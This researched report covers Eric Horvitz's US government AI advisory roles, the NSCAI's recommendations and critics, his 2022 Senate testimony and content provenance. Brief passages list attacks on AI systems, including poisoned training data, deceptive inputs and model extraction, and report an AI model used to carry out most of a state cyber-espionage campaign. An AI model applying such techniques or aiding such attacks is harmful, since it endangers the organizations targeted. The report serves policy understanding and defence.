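# Eric Horvitz's public policy service on AI: the National Security Commission on AI, the president's science council and Senate testimony

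## Who Eric Horvitz is and how he has advised the US government

Eric Horvitz is an American computer scientist and the Chief Scientific Officer of Microsoft. He holds a PhD and an MD from Stanford University, and he became known for research on how people and machines should make decisions under uncertainty when time and computing power are limited. He joined Microsoft in 1993 and spent 16 years there as a principal researcher, according to the People Matters article *Microsoft appoints its first-ever chief scientific officer*. He later directed Microsoft Research, with laboratories in the United States, Canada, Britain and India, and in 2020 the company created his present post for him. Microsoft describes the job as leading initiatives where science, technology and society meet, with an emphasis on AI, the biosciences and healthcare.

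Alongside his research, Horvitz has worked for many years on how AI affects society. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, from 2007 to 2009, he convened a 2009 meeting at Asilomar, California, on the long-term risks of AI. In 2014 he set up the One Hundred Year Study on AI at Stanford, in which a new panel reports every five years on the state of AI and its effects on people's lives. He co-founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies such as Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together with academics and civil-society groups, and he chaired its board. At Microsoft, he founded and still chairs the Aether Committee, which advises the company on the ethics and safety of its AI work.

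Horvitz advised the federal government mostly between 2019 and January 2025. He sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary 15-member body that Congress created in 2018, and then on President Biden's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts that each president appoints anew. While on the council, he also testified before a Senate subcommittee about AI and military cybersecurity. Throughout, he worked for Microsoft, which sells software and cloud computing to the same government. It is therefore important to distinguish Horvitz's own texts from those approved by a body on which he had one vote among many. Neither kind necessarily states Microsoft's position.

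### Commissioner, council member, witness

Congress set up the NSCAI through the annual defense law to work out how AI would affect national security and what the government should do about it. The leaders of six congressional committees picked twelve of the commissioners, including Horvitz, while the Secretary of Defense picked two and the Secretary of Commerce one. The commissioners split into groups by subject, which the NSCAI called "lines of effort", and Horvitz chaired the one on ethical and trustworthy AI. The commission produced interim reports, delivered a final report to the president and Congress in March 2021, and then closed. Its reports included draft legislation that members of Congress could adopt almost word for word. This gave its proposals a more direct route into law than those of most advisory bodies, though Congress could still ignore any of them. Horvitz abstained on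 one matter because of a real or apparent conflict of interest.

PCAST answers to the president instead. Its members come from outside the administration and need no Senate confirmation, as Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber explain in *Biden Names President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2021). President George H. W. Bush assembled the first council under that name in 1990, and similar panels go back to Eisenhower's in 1957. Subcommittees do most of the drafting, and the full council then votes on the report. Congress requires periodic outside reviews of certain federal programs, including computing research, and presidents have assigned those reviews to PCAST. Horvitz did this kind of work earlier, under President Obama, when he served in a working group on information-technology research.

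The council's output depends heavily on the president who appoints it. Obama's council issued more than 30 reports and reviews in eight years, while the one from Trump's first term, which was appointed late, issued two. Biden named 27 members on 22 September 2021, including Horvitz, bringing the total to 30. Thomas and colleagues list him as one of a handful of members from the information-technology industry, along with the chief scientist of Nvidia, the chief executive of AMD and the head of information security at Google Cloud. The rest included a Nobel laureate in physics, a former defense secretary, a former astronaut, climate scientists, physicians and the mathematician Terence Tao. AI was one of many subjects for the council. In describing the president's priorities that September, co-chair Maria Zuber mentioned lessons from the pandemic, climate change and how all Americans could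 benefit from scientific discoveries.

Horvitz co-led some of the council's studies but was never its co-chair. The National Academy of Medicine's biography *Eric Horvitz, MD, PhD* mentions the studies he co-led in healthcare and the biosciences. A co-lead has far more say over a text than a member who only votes on it. But the finished report is still the council's, and a sentence in it is weak evidence of what Horvitz thinks unless he has made the same point under his own name.

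A Senate committee or subcommittee invites its witnesses, with the majority party usually choosing most of them and the minority adding its own. Each witness submits a written statement, summarizes it aloud in a few minutes and answers the senators' questions. Written questions may follow, and the committee publishes the exchange as a hearing record. A witness's statement doesn't need colleagues' agreement or a vote, so testimony is the best guide to Horvitz's own views among the documents from his federal service. It is also where his views are hardest to separate from his employer's, because he appeared on 3 May 2022 as Microsoft's Chief Scientific Officer and Microsoft features the testimony on his official company page.

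None of this advice is binding. Congress did not have to pass what the NSCAI drafted, and senators do not have to act on a witness's testimony. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 limits presidential and agency panels to advising and leaves the decisions to officials. President Trump's order setting up the present PCAST, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), gives a fair picture of such a council's powers. The council advises the president and supplies technical information. Departments must give it information on scientific and technological matters when its co-chairs ask, so far as the law permits, and the co-chairs can request security clearances for members so that the council can advise on classified matters. Members receive travel expenses but no pay. The order gives them no power to instruct an agency, spend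 public money or issue a rule. Whatever influence Horvitz had in these posts came from access and the quality of the argument, and one can measure it only by what Congress, the White House and the agencies did afterwards.

### His federal roles by date

| Date | Body | Horvitz's part |
|---|---|---|
| Obama presidency (2009–2017) | PCAST working group on information-technology research | Member |
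| 30 November 2016 | Senate Commerce subcommittee, hearing on the state of AI | Witness |
| 2019 | National Academies workshop on AI and cybersecurity | Participant |
| 2019–2021 | NSCAI | Member; chair of the line of effort on ethical and trustworthy AI |
| 22 September 2021 to January 2025 | President Biden's PCAST | Member; co-lead of some studies |
| 3 May 2022 | Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity | Witness |
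| June 2024 or later | National Institutes of Health (NIH), working group on AI | Member |

Horvitz's role in the 2019 National Academies workshop was federal only in a loose sense. The Academies are private, non-profit institutions that advise the government under a charter from Congress, and their workshop proceedings record what speakers said without making institutional recommendations. The workshop is relevant here because it covered the subject Horvitz later testified about.

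Microsoft says he also served on advisory committees for the National Science Foundation, the NIH and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, the Pentagon's research funder), but gives no dates. He was also on the Board of Regents of the National Library of Medicine. These bodies mostly help agencies plan and fund research, and have little to do with the national-security and governance questions for which his advice is best known.

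### Where he stands at the end of 2026

Horvitz served on Biden's PCAST until the administration's last months, and probably to its end. A PCAST roster that notes another member's resignation on 7 October 2024 still lists him as a member. Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025. Three days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14177, which revoked the order that had established Biden's council and set up a new council. Horvitz's service therefore ended no later than 23 January 2025, a little over three years and four months after his appointment.

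The White House named the new council's first 13 members on 25 March 2026, as Taylor reported in *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026), and Horvitz was not one of them. Only two of the 13 had sat on an earlier PCAST: Lisa Su of AMD, who had served alongside Horvitz, and Michael Dell, who had served under President Bush. The White House said more appointments would follow, up to a limit of 24, but it has not announced Horvitz's appointment since. The council expires in January 2027 unless the president extends it.

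The kind of person appointed also changed. Taylor notes that earlier presidents mixed university researchers with people from industry, who usually came from technical roles, as chief technology officers or heads of research. Horvitz fits that description. Almost all of the 2026 appointees are current or former chief executives of major technology companies, and just one is a university scientist. *Scientific American* counted at least nine billionaires among them, in *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*. Nearly everyone with Horvitz's kind of background is absent, so his own absence should not be taken as a judgment on his advice in particular.

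The record of Horvitz's work for the NIH is less clear. In June 2024 two senior NIH officials, Tabak and Gregurick, presented *Creation of AI Working Group* (2024), a plan for a new group under the Advisory Committee to the Director, the panel of outsiders that advises the head of the agency. The group would propose a strategy for biomedical research with new AI methods. It would consider the data and computing this research would need, the privacy, security and ethical problems it might raise, and how to spread its benefits fairly. The presentation listed no members, but the National Academy of Medicine's undated biography of Horvitz lists him as a current member.

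The same wording appears on another of the academy's pages, *Committee Members*, beside a biography of the surgeon and broadcaster Sanjay Gupta that mentions a book published in September 2025. That page therefore took its present form in September 2025 at the earliest, well after Biden's council had ended. But people sometimes copy old biographies without checking them, and Microsoft describes Horvitz's NIH service as past. Microsoft may mean his earlier service on the Board of Regents of the National Library of Medicine, which is part of the NIH, in which case the two accounts don't conflict. Or the working group may have finished, or he may have left it.

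At the end of 2026, Horvitz has no known presidential or congressional appointment, and it is uncertain whether he still has a seat on the NIH working group. That seat would be a modest one, because the group deals with biomedical research and reports to a committee that only advises the NIH director. His other current positions are outside government. He sits on the advisory boards of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The National Academy of Medicine, a private body, also lists him on one of its committees.

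## The National Security Commission on AI and its rules for trustworthy systems

The NSCAI's 15 commissioners approved their final report on 1 March 2021, after two years of work. Eric Schmidt, the chair, had run Google, and Robert Work, the vice chair, had been deputy secretary of defense. They gave the main message in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commissioners thought that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade, and that the US military could lose its technical advantage in about the same time.

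NSCAI's *Final Report* set two deadlines. By 2025, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies should be "AI-ready". For the military, according to NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, that included troops with basic digital skills and access to the software and infrastructure they need. By 2026, federal spending on non-defense AI research should reach $32 billion a year. The commissioners wanted the budget to double annually until then, which implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021. Schmidt and Work estimated that reviving American chip manufacturing would cost perhaps $35 billion, and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the years to come.

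### Autonomous and nuclear weapons

The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human intervention. They argued in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if their makers design and test them properly and a human commander authorizes their use. Once a person has authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete it without approval of each step, though a weapon operating for a long time in a city may need fresh authorization more often than one under the sea. The commissioners also saw a humanitarian benefit, because more accurate target recognition might prevent civilian casualties. They cited a study that traced about half of the civilian casualty incidents caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentified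 targets.

The commissioners argued against a treaty partly because governments had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on what counts as one. Even with a definition, they argued, nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside a rival's weapons. They also expected Russia and China to break any promise they made, so a treaty would mainly constrain the countries that obey international law. If American allies signed and the United States did not, American and allied forces might also find it harder to fight together.

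The commissioners recommended that the United States and its allies agree on standards for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons instead of banning them. They also wanted talks with Russia and China about accidental escalation, and research into ways to verify a future agreement. They were open to regulating particular types of weapon once verification became possible.

They were stricter about nuclear weapons, holding that only humans should authorize their use. They asked the United States to say so publicly and to press Russia and China for the same commitment. AI could still help with tasks such as early warning.

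Campaigners against autonomous weapons responded that the commission was encouraging an arms race. Noel Sharkey of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the report "shocking and frightening" in the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*. *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reported that Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, objected to the commission's emphasis on matching Chinese and Russian investment.

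A more damaging objection is that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. An article in Just Security set out the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose a specific target, and so doesn't know exactly whom, where or when it will strike. If the weapon has learned what to target, even its developers may be unable to explain or predict its behavior. That makes it hard for a commander to make the judgments about civilians that the law requires of a human being. The ICRC therefore wanted international agreement on which types of autonomous weapon armies may use and in what situations, with a human able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

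The commission's chapter on testing, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, strengthens this objection. In the weapons chapter, the commissioners judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures can ensure safe and lawful weapons. But in the testing chapter, they wrote that traditional testing is insufficient for AI and that agencies lack common measures of whether a system will work as intended. The weapons chapter refers readers to the testing chapter for improvements, so the commissioners may have meant that the procedures would be adequate once the Pentagon had updated them. In that case, their confidence in American weapons depended on testing methods that nobody had yet developed.

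The commissioners were also inconsistent about verification. They acknowledged that nobody could verify a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, yet thought such a promise could still make war less likely. The same might be true of some limits on conventional weapons. The commissioners could plausibly reply that cheating on those limits would bring a larger military advantage, but that depends on the weapon and the limit, and it doesn't rule out the narrower rules that the ICRC proposed. By October 2022, 70 countries, including the United States, had acknowledged "serious concerns" about autonomy in weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

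Horvitz voted for the final report, weapons chapter included, but his own contribution lay elsewhere.

### Justified confidence and the Key Considerations

Representative Adam Smith of the House Armed Services Committee nominated Horvitz to the commission, according to the NSCAI's list of members. Horvitz chaired the ethics line of effort, which also included commissioners Jason Matheny, Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths. The group's main product was the Key Considerations, a set of practices for national-security agencies. The commission published an early version in July 2020 and attached a shortened one to its final report.

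Horvitz and three co-authors published the full text as *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021). They write that its ideas were instrumental in developing chapters 7 and 8 of the final report. Because Horvitz signed it, it is closer to his own views than those chapters are.

Chapter 7 is about justified confidence, which is trust in an AI system based on evidence from its design, testing and monitoring. The commissioners took the phrase from an international engineering standard, which requires stronger grounds for confidence the more people depend on a system. No system is perfect, so someone has to decide how much confidence is enough for a given use. In Chapter 8, on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights, the commissioners called for more public information about government AI, stronger oversight,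 and redress for people harmed by its use.

The Key Considerations turn these aims into practices in five categories: values and the rule of law, engineering, system performance, human-AI interaction, and accountability. Horvitz and colleagues wrote them because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had already adopted ethical principles for AI but had no common instructions for building systems that met those principles. They describe the practices as a minimum.

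One of the examples Horvitz and colleagues give is a health model with which the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center wanted to identify service members about to become medically ineligible to serve. An early warning could get someone treatment sooner, or send them into disability processing and end their career. Horvitz and colleagues compare the model to a commercial system that recommended which patients should get extra care and produced much worse results for Black patients than for white ones. They use the example only to discuss values, but it illustrates their other four categories equally well.

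Under values and the rule of law, the agency first decides which outcomes it will never allow. For example, it might forbid discharging anyone solely because the model issued a warning. It also works with the people affected to define fairness, because fairness has several definitions and a model sometimes can't satisfy all of them.

The agency then chooses a threshold, the level of estimated risk at which the model flags someone. Suppose the model screens 10,000 people, of whom 500 are close to ineligibility. With a low threshold, it might catch 450 of them but also flag 1,900 others, so only 19% of its warnings are correct. With a high threshold, it might catch 300 and wrongly flag 190, so 61% of its warnings are correct, but 200 people miss the chance of early help. Which threshold is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and that isn't an engineering question. Horvitz and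 colleagues want the agency to make the choice deliberately and document it.

Under the engineering practices, the developers of the health model would record where its training data came from, what uses the data was suited to, how they tested the model and when it would need retesting. The system would keep logs so that investigators could reconstruct why it flagged a particular person. A "red team" would try to make it fail, including through attacks, which Horvitz later discussed in his Senate testimony. The designers would also limit the damage from a failure, for instance by returning cases to ordinary medical review when the model behaved oddly.

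System performance means how well the model works in the conditions where people use it. A model trained on soldiers may do worse with sailors, so the agency would test it on each group and keep monitoring it after deployment. It would compare the model with the existing medical process, and test the model both alone and with doctors using it. It would also test the model's connections to other systems. If the health warnings fed into a model used for promotions, a mistaken warning could damage someone's career, even if both models had passed their separate tests.

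Human-AI interaction covers the doctor who receives the warning. The display should show how confident the model is, and that figure should match how often the model is right. Training should cover false alarms and missed cases, with a refresher whenever an update changes the model's behavior. Horvitz and colleagues also warn against treating a human reviewer as a guarantee of safety, because people get into the habit of approving what a computer recommends, and a doctor who confirms every warning adds little protection.

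For accountability, the agency names the people responsible for buying, running and maintaining the model. A service member can appeal, and staff can report concerns to someone such as an ombudsman. Appeals cover recommendations as well as final decisions, which is essential because the model formally only makes recommendations. Each national-security agency and each branch of the armed services would also have a full-time senior official for responsible AI. However, Horvitz and colleagues acknowledge a large gap, since no outside body existed specifically to oversee AI in national security.

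### Four cloud companies and a transparency lawsuit

Four of the 15 commissioners worked for companies that sell cloud computing. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy headed Amazon Web Services, Andrew Moore led AI at Google Cloud, and Horvitz was at Microsoft. The BBC noted that the commissioners served in a personal capacity, but many of their employers had bid for government AI contracts. Microsoft had won a $10 billion Pentagon contract that Amazon was challenging in court.

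Whittaker, a former Google employee who helped organize protests against the company's work on military drone footage, called the NSCAI an "extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" in *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021). She said the commission's proposals could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

Horvitz and Moore abstained from chapters 2 and 11 of NSCAI's *The Final Report* because of perceived conflicts of interest, VentureBeat reported. Chapter 2, "Foundations of Future Defense", covers what the Pentagon would need to use AI widely by 2025, including common digital infrastructure and faster purchasing. Chapter 11, "Accelerating AI Innovation", covers research funding and a national research infrastructure that would include cloud computing. Microsoft and Google stood to gain most directly from these proposals. The $32 billion target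 is in chapter 11, so it should be attributed to the commission and not to Horvitz.

The abstentions addressed only part of the conflict of interest. In other chapters, the commission urged the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly, which would also bring cloud companies business. VentureBeat reported no abstentions by Jassy or Catz. The conflict is also present in the Key Considerations, which cite several Microsoft tools and guides, though they also list tools from Google, IBM and the University of Chicago. Little in the practices favors a particular seller, and the testing and record-keeping would add to every supplier's costs.

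Horvitz answered the charge of bias at the meeting that approved the report. According to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), he said that the commission had involved civil-society organizations and academics in its work, and that he had abstained from developing recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector. His reply addresses a claim that the commission listened only to industry, but not the complaint about who had a vote. John Davisson, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made that complaint in Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021). He accepted that industry deserved a voice but wanted more members from human-rights and civil-society groups, because the rules would affect everyone.

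EPIC had also sued the commission for failing to follow federal transparency laws, and won. A judge ordered the NSCAI to announce its meetings, open them to the public and release records. In the NSCAI's *Preface*, the commissioners describe transparency as one of their guiding principles and list five public sessions, more than 2,500 pages released in response to information requests and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. These disclosures were substantial but, given the court order, not entirely voluntary.

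### Critics on civil rights and speed

Patrick Toomey, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told VentureBeat that the commission should have insisted on civil-rights protections before intelligence agencies and the military deployed these systems widely. Toomey (2021) added in *The Government is Racing to Deploy AI* that the systems could affect whom the government watches, puts on watchlists and even targets with lethal weapons.

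The commissioners addressed part of this by recommending mandatory risk assessments for government AI, better privacy assessments, independent auditing and a stronger Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Davisson praised several of these measures, but they mostly govern how an agency examines and reports on a system. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) criticized the commission for proposing no substantive limits on AI use for Congress to enact. The commission instead asked for a task force to recommend them. Davisson thought proposing limits was part of the commission's own job. He had a point, because Congress had told the NSCAI to consider ethics and the commissioners had drafted legislation on other subjects.

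In September 2020, before the commission finished its work, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence sent it *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*. They accepted that the United States should compete, but feared that pressure to deploy quickly would outweigh concern for safety. They also warned that automated systems could turn a small incident into a "flash war" before anyone could intervene. They asked for Pentagon incentives that put safety ahead of speed, safety standards in purchasing, emergency communication with rivals, and human oversight of highly destructive weapons.

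Much of this has a counterpart in the final report, including the talks with Russia and China, the rule on nuclear weapons and the new approach to testing. The commissioners also proposed a standing group of experts to advise agencies on responsible AI, which was close to an idea the three organizations had endorsed. The disagreement over speed remained. The commissioners wrote that facing AI-equipped adversaries without AI would be "an invitation to disaster", and they wanted the military ready within four years. In their summary, they gave no rule for what to do if a system missed its safety tests as the deadline approached.

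### What happened to the recommendations

Some of the commission's advice became law before its final report came out, because it had been sending Congress proposals since 2019. The commissioners wrote in their preface that Congress had adopted a number of these in the defense act for fiscal year 2021. In the same act, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which Horvitz and colleagues recommended that agencies use. NIST published it in January 2023. The commission planned to spend the six months after March 2021 working to get its remaining proposals into the next defense act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

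The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing, roughly the scale the commissioners had wanted, though a global chip shortage and many other advocates had also pushed Congress in that direction. Research funding did not keep pace. In May 2024, the Senate AI Working Group was still urging Congress, in its *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, to reach $32 billion a year "as soon as possible".

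Later policy matched the nuclear recommendation. The Biden administration committed the United States to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024.

Chapter 7 influenced later work on testing. A study of how the military evaluates AI quoted the chapter's call for an entirely new kind of testing (National Academies, 2023). An earlier workshop for the Army took the chapter's phrase "justified confidence" for its title (National Academies, *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence*, 2023).

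The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept both requirements. But the directive and the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI are both department policy, so a defense secretary can change them without a vote in Congress. EPIC asked for binding limits because of this weakness.

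*Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that military AI should need certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would have to document their tests, representative training data, known failures and appropriate uses. Horvitz and colleagues had recommended most of those records five years earlier in the Key Considerations, but judging by the proposal, the Pentagon had not made them a general requirement for winning a contract.

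## Cyberattacks, deepfakes and infrastructure: Senate testimony and the president's science council

On 3 May 2022, Horvitz testified before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity about how AI could help people attack and defend computer systems. He testified alongside Andrew Moore of Google Cloud, who had served with him on the NSCAI, and Andrew Lohn, who studied AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. Joe Manchin, the subcommittee's chair, told the witnesses he feared that the Pentagon was moving too slowly (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace*, 2022).

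### Four subjects in the 2022 statement

Horvitz (2022) began *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* with defense, arguing that AI can sort through far more warnings than human analysts can and recognize attacks that nobody has seen before. Employers needed the help because, by one industry estimate, the world was short of 2.72 million cybersecurity workers. He described a March 2022 attack on a shipping company in Lviv, Ukraine, in which Microsoft's models blocked data-erasing software the first time they encountered it. He mainly called for research on using machine learning at every stage of defense and for training for security staff.

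Most of his examples came from Microsoft's own products. Lohn (2022) was more reserved in *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace*, writing that some AI security tools had become foundations of the field while others were marketing hype, and that the two could be hard to tell apart. Attackers also learn to evade a tool once it has been trained on their habits.

Horvitz acknowledged that there was "scarce information to date" about the use of AI-powered cyberattacks in practice, but he expected them to become common, first among sophisticated attackers and then more widely as those attackers shared and sold their tools. He cited research, including a 2021 study in which AI-written phishing emails worked better than human-written ones. He urged Congress to fund research on both attack and defense, including the NSCAI's proposal for more work at DARPA, which Senator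 Jacky Rosen put at $20 million.

Lohn attributed the scarcity to how much attackers had already automated with ordinary software. A person only had to manage the process, so AI offered little extra. But he expected that to change. DARPA had held a contest for fully automated hacking systems in 2016 and never repeated it, while China had since held at least seven.

Horvitz had already worked on adversarial AI, meaning deliberate attacks on AI systems themselves, for chapter 7 of the NSCAI's report. He described four kinds of attack to the senators. An attacker can craft inputs that the system misreads, such as an image of a stop sign that looks normal to a person but that a computer mistakes for a yield sign. An attacker can also corrupt the data a system learns from, copy the model, or reconstruct private information from its training data. A 2020 Microsoft survey of 28 organizations had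 found that they were largely unaware of these attacks and spent far too little on protection. Horvitz recommended that federal agencies secure the data and software they use to build AI, and that the Pentagon require security reviews of its AI projects.

The witnesses disagreed about how common such attacks were. Horvitz wrote that Microsoft had seen an increase over five years, though he gave no count. Lohn knew of few public cases outside a laboratory, but said he had no access to classified or company data. Moore told the senators that attackers had targeted Google's systems in this way and that he had dealt with it himself. The companies probably knew of attacks that Lohn didn't, but without numbers, the subcommittee couldn't judge the scale.

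Horvitz's last subject was deceptive media. He warned that an enemy could fabricate a commander's orders or a news event, and cited a fake video in which President Zelensky of Ukraine appeared to call for surrender. Fakes also let liars dismiss genuine evidence of an atrocity as fabricated. He asked Congress to pass the Deepfake Task Force Act, which would have set up a national group on the problem, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. He also asked the Pentagon to adopt content provenance for its communications and news.

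### The American lead, and a grade of D

Manchin asked each witness whether the United States was ahead in AI. Moore said it was ahead but losing ground, and Lohn agreed that China was gaining. Horvitz thought the United States led in basic science and creative applications, but he said new techniques now spread around the world "like lightning". He worried more about computing power. He estimated that only about two places in the United States and a couple in China could train the largest models, which left university researchers behind.

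When Senator Mike Rounds asked for a grade on the Pentagon's use of AI, Horvitz gave "most of this country a D, maybe a C minus". He meant that hospitals and other institutions were also missing opportunities, and he praised the Pentagon's energetic efforts to catch up. Lohn thought the grade was too harsh because the military has to use AI against enemies who are trying to break it. Moore (2022) blamed organization more than technology. He wanted the Pentagon to connect its separate databases and train its own teams to build AI tools within hours or days of a new threat.

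Horvitz's answers came closest to the interests of his employer, Microsoft, when Senator Marsha Blackburn asked about Hafnium, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into Microsoft email servers that organizations ran themselves in 2021. He said the main lesson was that such servers are less secure than the cloud, and he advised businesses to let large technology companies protect their data. Moore also recommended the cloud. They had a good technical reason, since small organizations often fail to install updates. But Hafnium had exploited flaws in a Microsoft product, and Microsoft also sells the kind of cloud service Horvitz recommended.

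One failure at a cloud provider can expose many customers. In 2023, Chinese hackers entered Microsoft's cloud email and read the messages of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major cyber incidents, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate.

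### What he had asked for in 2016

Horvitz had first testified to senators about AI on 30 November 2016, before a Commerce subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) also lists as witnesses Moore, then a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) reports that the witnesses wanted more federal money for basic research and more students in computing.

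Horvitz (2016), speaking for Microsoft in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, also asked for easier access to government data, privacy protection, retraining for workers and research on AI's social effects. He did not ask for a law specific to AI. He wrote that government, industry and civil society should first develop guidelines together, and that formal industry standards might make sense later if they didn't impede innovation. He also warned briefly that attackers could corrupt training data, a danger he discussed at much greater length six years later.

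### Content provenance

Content provenance is a cryptographically signed record of a piece of media's origin and edits. Horvitz's team at Microsoft built a prototype in 2019. The company then co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which published an open technical standard in January 2022, four months before Horvitz recommended the approach to the Senate.

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that follows the standard. The camera writes a record of when and how it took the picture. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and stores it in the record. Then it signs the record with a secret key. When an editor crops the picture, the editing software adds the crop to the record and signs it again. A reader's software can later check that the signature is valid, that the signer is on a list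 of trusted signers, and that the picture still matches its hash.

Horvitz's team chose this method because they expected that, in the long run, neither people nor AI would reliably distinguish real media from fabrications. If they are right, software that looks for traces of fakery will eventually fail, and honest sources will need a way to prove that their material is genuine. Provenance can work even if fakes become perfect, but it helps only with material that has a record. As long as most genuine photographs lack one, a missing record gives a viewer no reason to think a picture is fake.

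A picture with a valid record can still be misleading. The photographer could have staged the scene, so viewers have to decide whether they trust the signer. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that an authentic signed history can also leave out an important event.

Horvitz has become more cautious in public. When OpenAI, Meta and Google announced that they would adopt the standard, he wrote in *Together* (Horvitz, 2024) that provenance was one important technology and that no single solution to deceptive content existed. Two years later, he and 11 Microsoft colleagues published a much longer list of problems in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) and concluded that no foolproof method exists.

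They examined signed records together with two other tools, watermarks and fingerprints. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the image that can lead to a stored copy of the signed record if someone has removed the original. A fingerprint is a code that stays roughly the same after small edits, so software can use it to search a database for similar images. Checks with all three tools could produce 60 combinations of results, and only 20 of these justified high confidence that the file and its record were unchanged. Some combinations are much more common than others, so the share of real images that would pass could differ from a third.

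Young and colleagues were especially concerned about attacks that make real images seem fake or fake images seem real. A real photograph with a trivial AI edit can get an accurate label saying that someone used AI, and viewers may then dismiss the whole picture. Forged credentials can make a synthetic image look like a photograph. To limit the confusion, Young and colleagues wanted public tools to show which part of an image changed and to display only high-confidence results by default.

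That second recommendation could hurt people who film human-rights abuses on ordinary phones. If viewers get used to seeing verified media, they may distrust genuine footage that has no record. The authors recognize this risk and suggest that journalists and investigators should be able to see the weaker evidence, but that would not help a witness trying to persuade the public.

The biggest change from 2022 concerns cameras. Horvitz had told senators that provenance could certify an image from the light entering the camera to the light leaving the screen, at least in secure systems. In 2026, he and his co-authors wrote that high confidence is not feasible when a conventional offline camera adds the provenance record, because the camera's owner or a thief may be able to tamper with it. Manufacturers would have to build protected hardware into the camera to make high confidence feasible.

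The standard has wide institutional support. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates in February 2026, and Google's Pixel 10 phone and some Canon, Nikon and Leica cameras can create signed records. *Content Credentials: Strengthening Multimedia Integrity in the Generative AI Era*, published in January 2025 by the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, and British, Canadian and Australian agencies, recommended the technology. This is close to what Horvitz had asked the Pentagon to do. Despite this support, Young and colleagues still expected most files to have no record that a checking tool could find.

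Laws may change this faster than persuasion has. Young and colleagues describe a California law that requires AI companies to put hidden labels in generated media from August 2026, large platforms to display provenance data from January 2027, and camera makers to offer the feature from 2028. They support legal requirements for methods that are ready, but they object to California's demand for labels that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", because a skilled attacker can remove even the best ones. Microsoft would have to comply with such rules, so it has a commercial interest in that argument, though Young and colleagues also cite independent research on removing watermarks.

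### The 2022 forecasts in 2026

Evidence of AI-powered attacks is no longer scarce. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. By Anthropic's account, the AI did 80–90% of the work. This fits Horvitz's prediction that sophisticated attackers would be among the first to use AI.

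The number of known software flaws has also grown since the hearing. Researchers and companies added about 29,000 to CVE, the main public catalogue, in 2023 and about 40,000 in 2024. Attackers may be able to exploit each flaw until organizations patch it.

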